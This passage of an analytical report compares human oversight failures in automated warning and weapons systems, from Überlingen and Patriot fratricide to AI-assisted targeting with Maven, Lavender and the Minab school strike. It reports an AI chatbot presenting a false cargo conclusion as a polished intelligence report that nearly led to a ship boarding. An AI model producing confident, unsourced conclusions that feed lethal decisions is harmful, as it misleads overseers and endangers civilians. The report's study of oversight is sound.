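The controller was working alone. His company had for years let one controller rest during quiet nights, and the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to the investigators' findings on the Aviation Safety Network site. The Tupolev's pilots could choose whether to obey the controller or TCAS, but had no clear rule for choosing. Descending might have been safe if the Boeing had stayed level, but it was disastrous because TCAS had already directed the Boeing to descend, as part of a coordinated plan that required the Tupolev to climb.

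### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Fox News reports that they also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, and mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

A Patriot battery's computers classify what its radar detects, exchange identification signals with friendly aircraft and show operators the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. On 23 March, the Tornado's identification system failed. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Register (2004) adds that the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on the technology and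 lacked equipment that might have helped them identify the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. Commanders later barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. But the board also found that identification systems performed poorly and that the military couldn't combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Requiring a crew to approve each launch is a weak safeguard if the crew sees only the classification it is supposed to check.

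In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued that any aircraft over Iraq was almost certainly American or British. This was strong evidence from outside the system, because when enemy aircraft are rare, most reports of one are false. It would have helped less if the crew thought the Tornado was a missile, because Iraq was firing missiles. Coyle therefore wanted much stricter rules on when to fire if crews couldn't tell aircraft from missiles. Commanders could have set such rules beforehand, when they had more than 60 seconds to decide.

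### What made the difference

| Case | What sensed | Who or what advised | Who could override | Time | Independent information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 warning | Nothing; test data entered the system | NORAD's computers | Duty officers and commanders | About 6 minutes until the check | Satellites and radars | Forces went on alert, then stood down |
| 1980 warnings | Nothing; a chip altered messages | NORAD's messages | Duty officers and commanders | Minutes | Direct sensor data | Bomber crews started engines, then stood down |
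| Petrov | Soviet satellites | Warning computer | Petrov could dispute it; superiors decided | Minutes | No radar confirmation | He reported a false alarm |
| Vincennes | Ship's radar and identification equipment | Crew | Captain and regional commander | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Another ship's view; own consoles to check reports | About 290 people died |
| Überlingen | TCAS and the controller's radar | TCAS and the controller | Pilots | Under a minute | Sight of the other aircraft | 71 people died |
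| Patriot (Tornado) | Patriot radar and identification signals | Patriot's computers | Battery crew | About 60 seconds | Other sensors, not connected | Two aircrew died |

People correctly rejected a machine's warning in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The Vincennes crew misreported mostly correct data, and at Überlingen both aircraft would probably have survived if both crews had followed the machine's instructions. Neither people nor machines should therefore have automatic priority.

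In every case, someone had formal authority to prevent the harm, so authority doesn't explain the different results. The American duty officers also had a separate source of evidence in front of them and enough time to consult it. Rogers's adviser had the correct altitude in front of him too and could have checked it in seconds, but he didn't look. That suggests putting the most important evidence where the person deciding will see it without searching. Fogarty recommended that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screen.

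The military could also respond to a missile warning in steps. Crews could start a bomber's engines to stay ready to act while officers checked the sensors, and could switch them off again. Rogers had no similar reversible step left after his warnings went unanswered, and he believed he could lose his ship if he waited. Reversible steps still carry some risk, because an opponent may see them and react. After the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", as the National Security Archive reports.

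### Selection and hindsight

These cases are well known because something went wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often people or machines are right. Suppose crews accept a machine's identification 1,000 times and it is wrong ten times. If each error leads to an inquiry, all ten reports will describe a crew that relied on the machine. The 990 correct identifications will produce no reports, although the crews relied on the machine in those cases too.

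Hart and Goldwater give some of the missing routine cases. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 conferences about routine events and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a conference with more senior commanders. GAO lists five because it includes the one on 6 June 1980, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says officers kept it from reaching that level. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by equipment faults, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

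On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The alarm apparently led Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

Hindsight also makes the decisive clue, the airliner's altitude, look more obvious than it was. Rogers recalled more than a dozen signs that had suggested the aircraft was hostile, including recent F-14 flights and warnings of an attack that weekend. One member of his crew misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Investigators could correct him from the tapes, but they couldn't recover what Rogers's console had displayed. The armed forces were also investigating themselves, and Crowe placed the main responsibility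 on Iran.

The nuclear cases are also limited because no real attack took place. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the evidence would have been right every time. The cases therefore can't show whether the officers who recognised false warnings would also have recognised a true one. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar doubt when they asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data.

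## Case reports from AI-supported intelligence and targeting, 2019–2026

Inquiries into the older incidents released tapes, transcripts and sensor records. Most equivalent records for military AI are still secret, so accounts of recent cases rely heavily on unnamed officials and on news outlets summarising one another. As before, the public mostly hears about cases that went wrong.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

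The US military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a permanent "program of record", according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

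Press accounts describe roughly these steps:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and other sensors supply data, along with written intelligence reports.
2. Image-recognition software picks out objects such as vehicles and people.
3. The system combines everything on one display, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude search and summarise documents.
4. The system suggests possible targets and helps staff to rank them and choose weapons.
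5. Staff review the proposed target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that buildings and other fixed targets usually come from lists that people compile over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Commanders can also order *target vetting*, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

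Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, which makes the human role a form of approval. But a commander can approve a target without looking at the images and reports behind it. Because Maven only proposes targets, it may fall outside Directive 3000.09.

### Barisha and Somalia

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home.

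Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge who was inside and what they intended, which the detection couldn't establish. If the commander knew only that a vehicle had appeared near the raid, he or she had little basis for telling labourers from reinforcements.

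Shabibi also examines civilian harm in Somalia and concludes that it increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed too. In March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the average harm per strike had stayed the same, total harm would have risen by 80% from 2017 to 2019 with no change in accuracy.

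Harm per strike would be a better measure, but it also depends on which targets commanders choose and how thoroughly anyone looks for victims. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts, so controls may have been loose regardless of the software. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven in the same period to test whether it made them safer or more harmful.

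### Lavender

Early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system designed to identify members of Hamas, according to a +972 magazine report cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Lavender reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time.

The +972 article, published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people Lavender had marked. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and this review often consisted of confirming that the target was a man.

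The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target under international law. The officers' accounts conflict with the military's over what Lavender does, but less so over the reviews, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Records of how long each review took, if the military kept them, would help show how the reviews were done in practice.

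Checking only that a target is male doesn't catch men wrongly marked as militants. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, and 100 of them, including 20 women, are not militants. The check removes the 20 women but leaves 80 errors among 980 men, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take less than six hours. To find the other 80 errors, officers would have to read the intelligence on each man, which takes much longer.

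### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 deaths, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, which show that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

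Explanations of why American forces struck the school come mainly from unnamed sources. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

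The targeting platform also displayed alerts to commanders that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. In Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

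American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Analysts could have checked fixed targets more slowly before the war, because the United States and Israel chose when to start it. The Patriot crew in 2003, by contrast, had about 60 seconds to identify an aircraft they hadn't expected. If checking a target takes half an hour, 63 analysts could check 1,000 in one eight-hour shift. If it takes four hours, the same analysts would need eight days. Decisions about staff and timing made before the war therefore limited the checks at least as much as the pace of the strikes did.

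Reports differ on Maven's role. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people for failing to notice changes in the images or to record public information about the school. They said the military was using AI at the time mainly to find unknown or moving targets. But The Decoder writes that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates. These accounts are compatible if Maven took many targets from existing lists and assigned them coordinates and priorities.

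In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarises the causes it identified as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts, so its headline puts more blame on AI than the findings do. The March and September sources could both be right, since the mistake apparently began in a database that people maintained, and commanders may then have assumed that the software had checked it.

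The official account has been slow to appear:

- In March, two unnamed officials told The Intercept, for *Pentagon Report* (2026), that preliminary findings held the United States responsible. The military opened a formal investigation, as WYSU reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
- In April, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer gave a first version of the report to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.
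- In May, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- In late September, the Pentagon had still not published them.

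President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report". The military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. Cohen's sources also said commanders never ordered the final stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

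Central Command has meanwhile worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also use more public information, and the rules for refreshing planned targets are stricter.

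These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the official database, so a person has to act on each flag. Commanders reportedly bypassed flags before Minab. If most entries for a country are old, an alert about an entry's age gives little reason to stop any particular strike. An alert that a wall and a second entrance have appeared is much more useful. It would be safer still if the system kept targets with old entries off the strike list until someone had looked at a recent image.

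### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a US intelligence report falsely stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a case in which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying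 intelligence and called off the operation.

The whole account rests on four unnamed sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That claim is hard to assess, since even a completed boarding might have led only to a diplomatic dispute. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment for the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

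The reports don't explain why the officials looked more closely. It may have been a routine check before any boarding, or someone may have found the claim suspicious. A routine check would probably catch the next such error, but if the officials relied on suspicion, they might miss it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint standard for catching them.

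A cargo ship's voyage takes days or weeks, so the military also had time to check, and it could recall its aircraft. A missile strike on a building has no similar reversible step.

### What the approvers could see

In three of these cases, the error was reportedly in material that the approver didn't have to open. In the Barisha case, the detection was correct, but the judgment about it was doubtful.

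| Case | What the approver had | Where the error lay | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barisha | A vehicle near the raid | The judgment about its occupants | More time watching it |
| Lavender, by +972's account | A man marked as a militant | The rating or the data behind it | The intelligence on that man |
| Minab | A site listed as a naval base, with alerts about old data | The database entry | A recent image, a web search or the 2019 note |
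| Chinese ship | A standard intelligence report | The chatbot's conclusion about the cargo | The manifest and intercepted signals |

Only the officials in the ship case are known to have gone back to the evidence in time. The report's familiar format had hidden how weak its central claim was. NORAD's faulty messages in 1980 were at least visibly inconsistent, but a language model can present a mistake in a tidy document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

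Adding approvers doesn't solve this if they all see the same conclusion, because they then share its errors. The repeated reviews of the Minab site seem to have failed in roughly this way.

Minab also shows that access to a warning is not enough. The alerts showed commanders that the data were old, but not that the building was a school. Finding that out would have taken more work on a day when they wanted many targets. Approvers need quick access to the original evidence and permission to delay a strike while they review it. In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

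### The case for AI targeting

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it makes strikes faster and more accurate. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Cooper said American forces in Iran used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the Minab strike.

There is strong evidence that AI speeds up planning. Albergotti reports that Maven, which supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. AI also planned much faster than people in the Air Force's 2025 experiments. Speed can protect soldiers and civilians if it lets a force stop a missile launcher before it fires, but it is worth much less against a fixed target such as a building.

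There is less evidence on accuracy, though the argument is reasonable. Software that compared old and new images of Minab might well have detected the wall and the entrance, and a web search would have found the school. The detection in Barisha shows that Maven can detect things people overlook, and the best system in the Air Force experiments produced more valid plans than people did. But none of this measures how often AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people compared with strikes that staff planned by hand.

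More accurate targeting could still cause more mistakes in total if it leads to many more strikes. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the extra strikes achieve.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address that question. He said they produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible, while leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The targeting may still have been accurate, since accurate strikes can serve a poor strategy. A veto over individual targets doesn't let an officer correct the strategy.

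The Pentagon could test the claim about accuracy on old target lists in which investigators have since found errors. It could mix in correct entries, then have some analysts review the material with Maven and others review it without. It could then compare how many errors each group caught, how many sound targets each group rejected and how long each group took. Some analysts in each group should receive only the finished target summaries, to measure how much the original images and reports help.
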